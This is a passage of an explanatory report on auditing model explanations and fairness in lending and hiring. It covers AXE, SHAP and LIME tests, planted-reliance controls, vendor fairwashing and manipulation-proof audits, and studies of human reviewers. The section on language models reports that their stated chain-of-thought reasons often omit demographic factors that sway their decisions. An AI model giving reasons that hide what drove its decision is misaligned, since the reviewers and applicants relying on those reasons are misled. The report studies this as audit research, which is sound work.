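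The experiment hardly tested this problem. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), which introduced the models, used uncorrelated features as the false ones in COMPAS and in Communities and Crime, so eight of the ten comparisons had a false feature that was easy to rule out. In German Credit, the false feature was an existing input, the loan rate as a percentage of income. It could have been correlated with gender, but its scores of 0.68 and 0.69 suggest that it revealed very little about gender. The dataset contains 690 men and 310 women, so always guessing the decision for men would match about 69% of a gender-based model's decisions.

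The Communities and Crime results give some sign of the problem. The remaining inputs scored 0.78 to 0.79 on average, compared with about 0.76 for the false features. The models didn't use these inputs either, but many facts about a community are correlated with its racial make-up. The closest correlate may have scored much higher than the average.

The three invented lending models from the section on protected features show how far AXE can go wrong if the analyst counts people as neighbours whenever they share the same value of the named feature. Model 2 approves by neighbourhood and never receives group membership. An explanation that names group membership alone still scores 0.71, because the model approves most of group A and refuses most of group B. Model 3 approves by debt, but also uses group membership to approve members of group B with long tenancies. For Model 3, naming group membership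 alone scores only 0.55, while naming debt alone scores 0.98, just 0.02 short of a perfect score, even though it leaves out the protected feature.

AXE also cannot distinguish between two models that make identical predictions on the data, because it uses only those predictions to evaluate an explanation. An explanation that named gender would therefore score the same for both of the credit models that Black and colleagues cited, although only one relied on gender. This limitation follows from the principle of on-manifold evaluation, which protects the test from manipulation but excludes information about how a model would treat unfamiliar cases. A lender that expects its applicants to change needs that information.

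Research on images supports the view that a model can contain information about a sensitive attribute while hardly relying on it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) measured how well such an attribute could be recovered from the internal features of models that read chest X-rays. The AUC was 0.924 for the model whose training data tied the attribute most closely to the diagnosis and 0.909 for a model trained on balanced data, even though the second model was much more accurate for its worst-served group.

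A high AXE score is therefore evidence that the named inputs, or something correlated with them, account for the model's decisions. The flip test can then show whether the model uses the protected column itself. For other named inputs, an analyst can compare each with its closest correlates.

### Comparing named inputs with random and correlated ones

Blattner and colleagues made that comparison in FinRegLab's credit-card study. They selected 3,000 applicants whose predicted risk of default was above 10%, the cut-off for approval. Companies and the research team used nine tools based on SHAP or LIME to name four inputs behind each rejection, because US lenders typically give rejected applicants about four reasons. The researchers then ran two tests.

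In the nearest-neighbour test, they found another applicant who closely matched the rejected one on the four named inputs, and checked whether the model would approve that person. If the four inputs account for the rejection, the model should usually reject the second applicant too. This test is much like AXE with n = 4 and k = 1. In the perturbation test, they changed the four inputs in the applicant's favour and recorded the change in predicted risk. They also ran both tests on four randomly chosen inputs.

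| How the four inputs were chosen | Complex models: neighbours approved | Complex models: change in risk | Logistic regression: neighbours approved | Logistic regression: change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest positive values | 4% | −4 points | 9% | −7 points |
| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 18% | −12 points |
| At random | 33% | 0 points | 27% | +1 point |

On the complex models, LIME did little better than a random choice, and changing the inputs it identified raised the predicted risk slightly on average. On the logistic regression, LIME did worse than SHAP in the neighbour test but better in the perturbation test. A lender can't assume that a method will work on a new model because it worked on the old one, or that it will pass both tests because it passed one.

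Tools that ranked inputs by absolute SHAP value did clearly worse on the complex models than tools that took the largest positive values. Ranking by absolute value can select inputs that counted in the applicant's favour, and those inputs cannot explain a rejection.

The comparison with correlated inputs directly addresses AXE's weakness. For each named input, the researchers changed the input most closely correlated with it instead. On the complex models, the inputs with the largest positive SHAP values always lowered predicted risk more than their correlates did. LIME's inputs did so only 56% of the time. The best tool's four changes would still have led to approval for only 15% of the applicants, because each input has little weight in a model with hundreds of them. A small effect is therefore a sign of a bad explanation only if random or correlated inputs have effects as large.

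To test explanations of group gaps, the study used a different method. The researchers reweighted the data so that an input named in the explanation, such as the number of bankruptcies, had about the same distribution among minority applicants and everyone else, then measured the gap again. For the boosted trees, reweighting on one named input raised the adverse impact ratio by 12 percentage points on average, compared with four points for a random input. Tools that combined SHAP importance with information about group differences beat the random choice 98% of the time, compared with 19% for tools that ignored how important an input was to the model. Reweighting on bankruptcies also changes how common other defaults are, so the measured effect of an input includes the effects of inputs correlated with it. This helps explain why removing the named inputs improved fairness so little.

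The researchers also changed the named inputs directly, and whether the gap narrowed depended on how it was measured. For the boosted trees, changing the inputs reduced the standardised gap for 68% of the lists but improved the adverse impact ratio for only 4%. An analyst should test an explanation of a gap with the same fairness measure they will use to choose between the candidate models.

Blattner and colleagues' results show that some explanations are better than others, and better than chance. They cannot establish that any explanation is correct, because the researchers did not know which inputs determined their models' predictions.

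### Checking that differences between models are real

A developer who uses explanations to choose between models needs to know whether a difference between two explanations reflects a difference between the models. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* checks this with metamorphic testing, a software engineering technique for programs whose correct output is unknown. The tester specifies how outputs should relate to one another and looks for violations.

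The researchers trained 85 models on a dataset of Californian house prices and 85 on a dataset of red wine quality. For each dataset, they kept the models with a squared error within 15% of the best, 16 for housing and 27 for wine. They then altered inputs by a fixed amount and checked whether five relations held. The table shows how often each relation failed.

| Expected relation | SHAP, housing | LIME, housing | SHAP, wine | LIME, wine |
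|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top-ranked input affects the prediction more than the bottom-ranked one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Two models with the same top input respond to it in the same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| Two models with different top inputs are each more sensitive to their own | 76% | 72% | 66% | Too few pairs |
| Inputs with attributions near zero have little effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
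| The top two attributions are in proportion to their effects | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The third relation matters most for choosing a model, and it usually failed. When SHAP named different top inputs for two models, the models' sensitivities seldom differed in the way the explanations implied. The result was close to what random attributions would give. On the wine data, LIME named the same top input for almost every model in every test case, although the models came from two families. That could mean that one input dominates, or that LIME fails to show differences between the models.

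These results are a good reason for caution, but a violation doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong, because SHAP and a sensitivity test measure different things. The researchers treat violations as a reason to investigate further. They used only 50 test cases per dataset, and for house prices, the top input under SHAP differed between models in only 10% of comparisons.

A lender can apply the third relation without the rest of the framework. Suppose SHAP ranks postcode as the top input for one candidate model and income for another, and the lender therefore prefers the second. Changing applicants' postcodes should change the first model's predictions more than the second's. If the predictions change by an average of two points in the first model and three in the second, the lender has no reason to think that the second relies less on postcode.

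### Planting a known reliance

The tests so far examine a model whose workings are unknown. An analyst can also train a model that is known to use a protected feature and check that the explanation method identifies it. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) modified datasets so that they knew what a correct attribution would be. They found several deficiencies in three common methods for images and text, and recommended that developers test new methods this way before deployment.

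For a lending model, the analyst can copy the training data and, in a random 20% of cases, replace the recorded outcome with one that depends only on the protected feature. The analyst then trains the same kind of model on the altered data, with the protected feature among its inputs, and uses a flip test to confirm that the model has learned to use the feature. Next, the analyst explains the model with the same software, settings and reference group as for the real candidate models, and records where the protected feature ranks in the explanation. The analyst should keep this test model away from any system that makes real decisions.

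Repeating this with smaller shares of altered outcomes shows how much reliance the method can miss. Suppose the analyst trains 30 models at each level, and the protected feature is among the top three inputs for all 30 models when 20% of outcomes are altered, for 24 at 10% and for nine at 5%. If the feature is not in the top three for a real candidate, the analyst can be fairly confident that the candidate does not rely on it as heavily as the models at 20%, but cannot rule out reliance as weak as that of the models at 5%. Even if the method detects the feature in all 30 models, its true miss rate at that level could be as high as about 10%.

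How strongly a model relies on an input needs its own check, because an explanation method can find the right input and misjudge its importance. *HullProbe* (2026) tested this with ship classifiers that had learned to use a planted hull colour. Five training methods reduced this reliance to different degrees. The effect of swapping the colour differed by up to 0.27 between the resulting models, but the share of the attribution that fell on the hull differed by no more than 0.05, so the models would have looked nearly identical to a developer who compared the attributions. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) provides 130 image models with 18 kinds of planted reliance, including demographic cues, and a setting that controls the strength of each.

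The control also needs models that do not use the feature, to reveal false alarms. The analyst can shuffle the protected column before training so it carries no information. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* uses a harder test, in which an input differs between two simulated groups but has no connection with the outcome. A well-trained model should ignore that input, so a method that reports unequal treatment is detecting the difference in the groups' data instead of a difference in how the model treats them.

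Passing the control shows that a method works on ordinary models of this type. It is much weaker evidence that the method works on a vendor's model, because the vendor could have designed the model so that the method gives misleading explanations.

### An order for the tests

The analyst should decide what counts as a pass before seeing any results, and then work through the tests in this order:

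1. Check that all the explanations use the same software, settings, coding of inputs and reference group.
2. Ask whether a direct test would answer the question. If the question is whether a model uses the protected column, run the flip test first and use explanations only for what remains.
3. Run the planted-reliance control. If the method misses a reliance large enough to matter, replace the method before going on.
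4. Calculate AXE for each candidate's explanations. For comparison, calculate it for random inputs, for the closest correlates of the named inputs, and for the protected feature alone.
5. Alter the named inputs by realistic amounts, then do the same with random and correlated inputs. The named ones should have the largest effect.
6. Where two candidates' explanations differ, alter the inputs in question in both models and check that the predictions differ accordingly.
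7. Repeat steps 4 and 5 separately for each protected group, because an explanation can be accurate on average and poor for one group.

Steps 4 and 5 have different weaknesses, so the analyst should run both. AXE can give a high score to an input that the model never uses, and perturbation can miss deliberate deception. If AXE gives the protected feature a much higher score than the inputs named in the explanation, the analyst should investigate even if the perturbation test finds nothing wrong.

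### What an outside auditor needs

| Test | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Agreement with a reference | The model's coefficients, or a model whose workings are already known |
| AXE and the nearest-neighbour test | Real cases, the model's predictions and the explanations |
| Flip test, PGI and PGU | The ability to run the model on altered cases, plus explanations for PGI and PGU |
| Reweighting test for group gaps | Real cases, the model's predictions and each person's group |
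| Comparisons between candidates | The ability to run every candidate on the same altered cases |
| Planted-reliance control | Training data, the training procedure and the settings of the explanation method |

AXE needs the least cooperation, since an auditor can calculate it from a file of past decisions and their explanations, but the file has to be genuine. Popoola and Sheppard cite a proof that fairwashing remains possible even when a model's predictions are public, if the auditor relies on explanations produced after training and does not inspect the model directly. Such audits can find problems but cannot rule them out.

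In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained neural networks to act as auditors and measured how much different levels of access helped them. They varied how much of a model each auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large the auditor was. More queries and a larger auditor improved estimates of the gap between two groups' average predictions more than a view inside the model did. Access to the model's internal calculations was decisive for detecting whether a developer had reported the model's real response to a query or its response to a different input, and access to the earliest layers helped most.

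These experiments used thousands of small classifiers that the researchers trained themselves, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to a commercial credit model. The general result is still useful when negotiating with a vendor that refuses to show its model's internals. The vendor could offer more queries instead, which may be enough to audit approval rates. Extra queries are a poor substitute, however, if the auditor suspects that the vendor is altering the answers.

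A well-designed audit can make altered answers easier to catch. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) proposes a procedure that forces a dishonest provider to change many more answers to hide the same amount of unfairness. In simulations where the provider tried to hide half of its unfairness, the procedure often roughly doubled the chance of detection with the same number of audit cases. It worked poorly for small groups. In one dataset, where the smallest protected group made up about 8% of cases, the chance of detection remained very small.

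An auditor should also confirm that the model supplied for the audit is the one the lender uses. One way is to take a random sample of recent decisions from the lender's records, run those applications through the supplied model, and ask the lender to explain every difference.

### When an explanation fails

A failed test is evidence against the explanation, and the model may still be sound. The analyst should first check the settings and the data, then repeat the test. If the method also fails the planted-reliance control, it is unsuitable for that kind of model, and the analyst should set aside its results for every candidate of that kind, including any that looked reassuring.

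The analyst can then try another method, but should not keep trying until one passes. If an analyst tests ten methods and keeps the one with the highest AXE score, part of that score will be luck, as it is when a developer keeps the fairest of many models. The analyst should retest the chosen method on cases not used to choose it.

If no explanation method passes, the organisation can still compare the candidate models on approval rates, error rates, flip tests and performance on outside data, but it won't have a reliable account of individual decisions. A US lender must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, so it should prefer a model that people can read directly or one whose explanations pass.

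If one vendor's model fails the flip test while similar models pass with the same method, the lender should ask for direct access to the model and repeat the test on its own computers, using its own applicants. If the vendor refuses, the lender can reject that model and lose little, since the others are equally accurate.

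## Whether people choose better models when shown explanations

An accurate explanation improves a decision only if the reader draws the right conclusion from it. A developer may overlook a real problem that the explanation shows, or worry about something harmless. Researchers have tested this by showing people explanations and asking which model they would deploy.

### The LIME experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on people in 2016, using two versions of the classifier that sorts documents into Christian and atheist. They trained the first on the original newsgroup posts, and the second on the same posts after removing many of the irrelevant words that happen to separate the two classes. To estimate how well the classifiers would do in the real world, they collected 819 web pages for each class.

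| Classifier | Accuracy on held-back posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

A developer who relied on the held-back posts would choose the wrong classifier. With a tolerance of two percentage points, the cleaned classifier would not qualify as a candidate.

The researchers recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers had a basic knowledge of religion but no expertise in machine learning. Each worker saw six documents, with explanations of up to six words from both classifiers side by side, and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. The experiment had four versions, with 100 workers each. The explanations came either from LIME or from a simpler method that deletes words until the prediction changes, and the documents were chosen either at random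 or by a procedure called submodular pick.

Submodular pick looks for a few documents whose explanations cover as many important words as possible. It first scores each word across all the documents:

importance of a word = √(sum of the absolute weights that LIME gives the word)

The procedure then repeatedly adds the document whose explanation contributes the most importance from words not yet covered. Suppose one document's explanation contains two words with importance scores of 5 and 3, a second contains the same word scored 5 and a new word scored 2, and a third contains a single new word scored 4. The procedure picks the first document, then the third, because the second would add only 2.

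With LIME and submodular pick, 89% of workers chose the better classifier, give or take about six points, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Workers also did well in the other three versions, though noticeably worse with random documents.

In a second experiment, workers tried to improve the original classifier by marking words for removal. Ten workers each produced a new classifier, five more people revised each of those, and a third round brought the total to 250. Accuracy on the web pages rose, and each chain of three workers took less than 11 minutes. With submodular pick, workers removed about 200 words on average. At least half the workers agreed on 174 of these words, but all of them agreed on only 68.

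In the third experiment, 27 people trained in machine learning judged a classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves. Ribeiro and colleagues had deliberately trained it on 20 photos in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Participants first saw ten predictions without explanations. The model got two wrong, mistaking a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. At this point, ten people trusted the model, and 12 suggested it might be using the snow or background. After they saw LIME's explanations for the same photos, three trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

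These are large effects, but both flaws were easy to recognise. The experiments also had no group that studied the models' errors for the same time without explanations. In the husky experiment, everyone answered the same questions twice, so some might have noticed the snow on a second look even without explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people examined many mistakes on the newsgroup data and still missed its problems. This suggests that studying errors alone would not have been enough, but those people were doing a different task.

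### Models that give the same answers

Ribeiro and colleagues also simulated a choice between equally accurate models. They added ten artificial features to a set of product reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature was twice as common in one class as in the other, but in the test data it was equally common in both. They trained pairs of random forests and kept those whose validation accuracy differed by no more than 0.1% but whose test accuracy differed by at least 5%. A simulated user looked at some explanations, marked any artificial features as untrustworthy, and chose the model with fewer predictions that depended on them. LIME with submodular pick led to the right choice most often. The explanations therefore contained information that validation accuracy did not. But the simulated user recognised every artificial feature it saw, which is often the hardest part for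 a real person.

In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited 60 people from universities and an online forum, none of whom had worked on explainable AI. Participants looked at five images that three classifiers had given the same labels, and used explanations of those labels to pick the classifier that would be most accurate on new images. The classifiers' actual accuracies were 84.1%, 71.6% and 56.5%.

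Each participant saw one of four kinds of explanation. After a first attempt, a third spent 15 minutes rereading material about the explanations, a third discussed it with the chatbot LLaVA-1.5, and a third discussed it with EMCEE, a version of LLaVA-1.5 that the researchers had trained to answer questions about explanations. Then they all tried again. The table shows the percentage of correct choices, which would be 33% from guessing.

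| Explanation method | First attempt, all groups | After rereading | After LLaVA-1.5 | After EMCEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 79% | 84% | 84% | 92% |
| SHAP | 47% | 48% | 60% | 80% |
| LIME | 36% | 32% | 44% | 52% |
| Integrated Gradients | 21% | 24% | 28% | 44% |

People chose well from the start with Grad-CAM, which colours the regions of an image that matter most to the prediction. They did no better than guessing at first with LIME or Integrated Gradients. The chance to ask questions helped, while more time with the explanations made little difference. Each figure after the first attempt comes from only five people, so the differences between individual results are uncertain.

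Zhang and colleagues chose images for which the more accurate classifier had the more sensible explanation. They say they were testing whether people understand useful explanations, not whether explanations are usually useful. A developer can't assume that the more accurate model will have the more sensible explanation, and could also learn from an ordinary test set that one model is 28 points more accurate than another.

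The discussions also increased people's trust in the explanations, including the ones that worked badly. Among those who discussed Integrated Gradients with EMCEE, average trust rose from 3.85 to 4.50 on a seven-point scale, although more than half of their final choices were wrong. Reviewers rated 80% to 87% of a sample of the chatbot's answers as factually correct, depending on the type of question. An organisation that uses a chatbot to help reviewers should check its answers about the explanation method as well as the explanations.

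### What explanations add to seeing the errors

Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, included the comparison that the LIME experiments lacked. They trained two models to detect buses and trains, one of them on data with cars, vans and trucks mislabelled as buses and trains. People with some experience of machine learning studied 32 practice images alongside both models' predictions and confidence. They then answered 15 questions, 12 about which model was more likely to be right on a particular image and three about which to deploy at a station.

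People who saw no explanations answered 67.8% of the questions correctly. The others saw explanations with the practice images only or with the test images too. Some of them saw an "oracle", an artificial explanation designed so that the difference between the two models' highlighting always indicated the right answer.

| Explanation | Practice images only | Practice and test images |
|---|---|---|
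| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 48.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 68.6% | 66.7% |
| Oracle | 72.2% | 75.6% |

None of these results differed significantly from 67.8% once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons. However, the study had only 42 usable participants in seven groups, too few to rule out a useful benefit. The published margins of error are also too narrow, because they were calculated as if each person's 15 answers were independent. A study would need about 200 independent answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 68% to 80%, and most of these groups gave about 90.

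The participants' comments help explain why even the oracle added so little. Of those who saw it, 42% noticed that one model mistook cars for buses, compared with 17% of those without explanations, but their answers were not clearly better. Others misread the highlighting, and one thought a model was looking for "long horizontal smears". In a second task, participants predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a model's prediction. Of the people without explanations, 83% described the simple pattern that blurring did not change negative predictions, compared with 13% of those who saw SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. The explanations may have drawn attention to the details of single images.

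Results for tables of data depend heavily on the explanation method. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) tested several methods on text and tables, and found that only LIME on tables definitely helped people predict what a model would do. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), online workers, 20 per group, judged how changing an input would affect a model's output. They were right 69% of the time with LIME and 41% with SHAP. A program trained on 16 examples to do the task from the same explanations was right 95% of the time with LIME and 53% with SHAP, so SHAP's explanations contained little of the information the workers needed. This fits the proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that SHAP cannot guarantee an answer to such questions. A developer could use a similar program to check whether an explanation contains the relevant information before asking people to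 read it.

Even when people can read a model directly, they may miss its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports randomised experiments with 3,800 participants. The models all made the same predictions but differed in their number of inputs and in whether participants could see how they worked. People who saw a transparent model with few inputs were better at predicting its output, but no better at following its predictions when doing so would have helped them. People with transparent models were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes. The researchers suspect that the extra information overloaded them. The participants were using a model's predictions, not choosing between models, but the result is a reason not to assume that a readable model makes its errors obvious.

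### When the flaw involves a proxy

Reviewers may also miss a problem because they do not know what an input reveals. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 350 people in the United States. (This Goyal is not the lead author of the audit-access study.) Participants judged whether loan applicants would repay on time, with help from a model that favoured men. The researchers had added invented genders and universities to real loan records. Some participants saw a model that used gender directly, and others saw one that used university and counted attendance at a women's college against the applicant. In each round of ten applicants, the model predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay.

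Explanations made people more likely to notice that the model was unfair when it used gender, but not when it used university. In both cases, people with explanations approved fewer women than people without them, so noticing the bias did not lead to fairer decisions. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the explanations may have helped people justify the model's predictions. Explanations also made decisions more accurate, but the researchers had assigned the genders so that women repaid less often, which meant that agreeing with the model improved accuracy.

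Before a second round, the researchers told participants that the model approved too few women. Some of those with the university model also learned which universities were associated with women. Without explanations, learning both facts made people more likely to call the model unfair but did not significantly change their decisions. Combining disclosure with explanations led people with the university model to notice the bias more often and make fairer decisions. For the model that used gender, the combination increased approvals of women, but the ratio of women's to men's approval rates did not rise significantly.

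This experiment is about correcting one model's decisions, so it is only indirect evidence of how people would choose between two models. Even so, it gives developers good reason to tell reviewers about known proxies and gaps between groups before showing them any explanations. A reviewer who does not know that a university is a women's college has no reason to worry when it appears in a list of inputs.

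### What separates the successes from the failures

Explanations helped most when they showed something people could immediately recognise as irrelevant, such as a word from an email header or the snow behind a wolf. They helped least when the problem required outside knowledge, as with the universities, or when the explanation was hard to read. This is consistent with Adebayo and colleagues' finding that people did not reject models that used shortcuts they did not suspect.

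There is only weak evidence that seeing models side by side helps reviewers, although it seems useful because a reviewer who sees only one explanation has to guess what a better model would look like. People compared models side by side in the successful text experiment, but they also did so in Im and colleagues' study, which found no clear benefit, and the husky experiment succeeded with a single model. None of these studies gave some people one model and others two while keeping everything else the same.

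None of these studies asked people to choose between models of equal overall accuracy. The text classifiers differed in accuracy by more than five percentage points on the held-back posts, and Zhang and colleagues' classifiers differed by much more. The simulated users did choose between equally accurate models, but they already knew which features to distrust. An organisation therefore cannot assume that its reviewers would match the 89% success rate from the LIME experiment.

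### Why explanations may not change decisions

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that explanations "rarely influence real-world workflows" because researchers keep inventing methods without first deciding what the explanations are for. They used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from leading machine-learning conferences. About 77% proposed a new method, while 11% formally defined what the explanation should achieve and 11% included a user study. These figures are approximate, since the language model's answers matched the researchers' on 22 of the 25 they checked.

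In a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanations, 18 had chosen a method partly because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 10 because it had rigorous research behind it. Fifteen did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and 13 had trouble fitting explanations into their work. Eight had not checked whether their explanations were faithful to the model or had assumed they were.

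The survey supports the criticism of how people choose and check explanations more strongly than the claim about explanations' influence on decisions. It did not measure how often an explanation changed a decision, and 26 of the 34 respondents said that explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that people with good experiences may have been more likely to take part. They also cite *Interpreting Interpretability*, a 2020 study of data scientists by Kaur and colleagues, as evidence that practitioners can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand and misuse.

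Their remedy is a checklist for research papers, which also works for choosing a model. Its items are a precise definition of the goal, claims that an experiment could refute, a test of faithfulness, a concrete use, and an evaluation with the intended users. For example, a lender could define its goal as finding which of two models relies less on postcode. The claim that the first model relies less on it would be false if changing postcodes altered more of that model's decisions than of the second's. The lender would then test the explanations for faithfulness, and check whether its reviewers choose the right model more often with the explanations than without.

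Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that better foundations for explainability would, among other things, make it possible to compare models that perform similarly but reason differently. One objection is that useful methods often come before theory, as they did in deep learning. They answer that deep-learning researchers could see their models improving on shared benchmarks, while explainability has no comparable measure of progress. This answer is persuasive for model selection, where each study has used its own task and few have included a group without explanations.

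### Who should look, and what to write down first

The reviewers should include someone who knows how the data were produced and what each input reveals about people. Skill in machine learning is less important, since the workers who picked the better text classifier had none. Several people should review the models separately before discussing them. In the word-removal experiment, people mostly agreed on which words to remove, but only a third of the words were chosen by everyone, so a single reviewer could easily miss something.

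Before anyone sees an explanation, the reviewers should write down:

- which inputs the model should not rely on, and why
- which inputs are known proxies, and for which groups
- what result would make them reject a candidate or prefer another
- which direct test will confirm or refute a suspicion.

People choosing between two models might decide beforehand, for instance, to prefer the other candidate if a model often has postcode among its top three inputs and changing the postcode alters more than 2% of its decisions. Without such a rule, they can easily find a reason afterwards for choosing the model they already liked.

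The reviewers should then look at the candidates' predictions, errors and group outcomes, and record a provisional choice. They should see the explanations only after that, and then choose again. If the explanations never change anyone's choice, the organisation is spending time on them for little benefit. When a choice does change, the organisation can use the direct test to check whether the change was justified.

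Reviewers should see every candidate model's explanations for the same cases, side by side and in random order, without the vendor's name or the model type. Submodular pick is a reasonable way to choose some of the cases. Reviewers should also see cases on which the candidates disagree and cases from each protected group.

An organisation can test its reviewers as well as its explanations. It could show them two similar models, one deliberately built to rely on a protected feature or proxy, without telling them which is which. Suppose nine of ten reviewers reject the flawed model, but six also reject the sound one. They are good at finding problems but raise many false alarms, so the organisation should not reject a candidate on their judgement alone.

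## Choosing between language models for decisions about people

An employer that screens applicants with a language model gives it a job advertisement, a résumé and instructions, and asks whether to interview the person. The models covered so far use a fixed list of inputs, but a language model reads free text, so there is no column for race or sex to delete. Names, pronouns, colleges, clubs and wording all carry information about protected features, and removing the names does not get rid of it. In a test with 620 résumés, *Beyond the Name* (2026) found that the prose alone still revealed the applicant's group about 76% of the time.

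The employer usually can't retrain these models, but it can still apply a tolerance. Experienced recruiters can judge several hundred past applications, and the employer can count how often each model agrees with them. It should treat each combination of model, version, prompt and answer format as a separate option, because changing any of these can change who gets an interview.

Three kinds of evidence can help the employer choose: the reasons a model writes for its decisions, paired tests that change only a signal of group membership, and readings of the model's internal activity.

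### Stated reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An analyst can check whether this reasoning is faithful by changing one factor in an application and recording whether the decision changes and whether the reasoning mentions the factor. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) scores a model by the correlation between these two results across many cases. The most worrying result for an employer is a factor that changes decisions but never appears in the reasoning.

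Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for such factors in seven models that made decisions on hiring, loans and university admissions. They flagged a factor if it significantly changed a model's decisions but was mentioned in the model's reasoning in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed. The table gives the largest effect of a flagged factor on each model's acceptance rate, in percentage points. All these effects favoured women or minority applicants.

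| Model | Gender | Race or ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.1 (loans) | 5.8 (admissions) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.0 (hiring) | 5.1 (admissions) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.3 (admissions) | None found |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.0 (hiring) | 3.4 (hiring) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.1 (loans) | 3.1 (hiring) |
| QwQ-32B | 6.0 (admissions) | 5.1 (hiring) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.1 (hiring) | 6.0 (loans) |

About a third of the effects in the study have confidence intervals that include zero, so individual estimates are uncertain. The consistent direction of the effects is stronger evidence than any one estimate.

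In one example, Claude Sonnet 4's decision on a loan application changed when the researchers added a sentence about religion. Its reasoning never cited religion. In one version, it treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem, and in the other, it judged that good credit outweighed the same ratio. A reviewer who read only one of the explanations would have found nothing wrong.

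Grok 4.1 Fast's responses mentioned demographic factors far more often than the other models' did. One race-related factor appeared in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. These counts include responses that mentioned the factor only to dismiss it. An employer that preferred reasoning with no reference to race would choose GPT-4.1, although race influenced both models' hiring decisions to about the same degree without being mentioned.

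The reasons a language model states can be accurate about ordinary factors and still leave out sensitive ones. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026) analysed 21,143 reasons that language models gave for recommending a doctor. The models mentioned ratings and prices roughly in line with their measured influence. Gender and ethnicity accounted for 3.0% and 3.5% of the influence on the models' choices, but each appeared in at most 0.03% of the reasons. In *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026), changing a patient's ZIP code shifted Gemini's advice by 11 percentage points, but none of the 2,100 responses mentioned location, income, cost or access to care.

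There is some evidence in favour of self-explanation. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own decision about it would change, and larger models succeeded more often. An employer can check such an explanation by running the model on the edited text. But a more convincing explanation isn't necessarily a better one. When one prompt used rationales to guide the edits, they looked more like human explanations but were less faithful.

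### How to run a paired test

A paired test does for text what the flip test does for a table. It began as a way to study human employers, when researchers sent out fictitious résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. An employer can test a language model as follows:

1. Collect job advertisements and résumés like those the model will handle, and use the full prompt and answer format planned for deployment.
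2. Make two versions of each résumé that differ only in a group signal, such as the name. Use many names for each group, so that the result doesn't depend on a few of them.
3. Submit each version in a separate request with the same settings.
4. Count the pairs in which the model accepts only one of the two versions, and record which one.
5. Repeat the test with two names from the same group, to see how often any change of name alters the decision.
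6. Repeat it with other signals, such as pronouns, colleges and memberships.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a test of this kind on 14 models, with 24,024 pairs of applicants for each. GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted only the applicant with the distinctively White name in 953 pairs (b) and only the applicant with the distinctively Black name in 443 (c). The other pairs do not affect the gap, because the model treated both applicants alike. With n pairs in total, the difference in selection rates is

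(b − c) / n = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(1,396 − 10.8) / 24,024 = 0.155 points

The 95% margin of error is therefore 0.30 points, which gives an interval from 1.82 to 2.43. Several pairs shared each job advertisement, so the pairs were not fully independent. Gao and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole advertisements and got the same interval.

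Choosing between two models requires a larger test than detecting a gap in one. Suppose an employer runs 1,000 pairs through each. Model A accepts only the man in 40 pairs and only the woman in 20, so its gap is 2.0 points, plus or minus 1.5. Model B accepts only the man in 30 and only the woman in 25, so its gap is 0.5 points, also plus or minus 1.5. Only Model A's gap is statistically significant, but this doesn't establish that B is fairer. The two gaps differ by 1.5 points, with a margin of error of about 2.1 points if the errors are independent. With 10,000 pairs and the same rates, the margin would be about 0.7 points, and the employer could conclude that B has the smaller gap.

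The employer should also set the largest acceptable gap in advance and require the whole interval to fall within it. With a limit of one point, Model B would fail a test on 1,000 pairs because its true gap could be nearly two points. It would narrowly pass on 10,000 pairs, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.96 points.

A model can reverse many decisions and still have a small gap. Changing the name altered 2.3% of Gemma-4-31B's decisions and 15.2% of Llama-3.1-8B's, but Llama's gap was only 3.0 points because many of its reversals went in opposite directions and canceled out. The same-group test in step 5 would show how many of these reversals are unrelated to race.

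### Results depend on the version and the test

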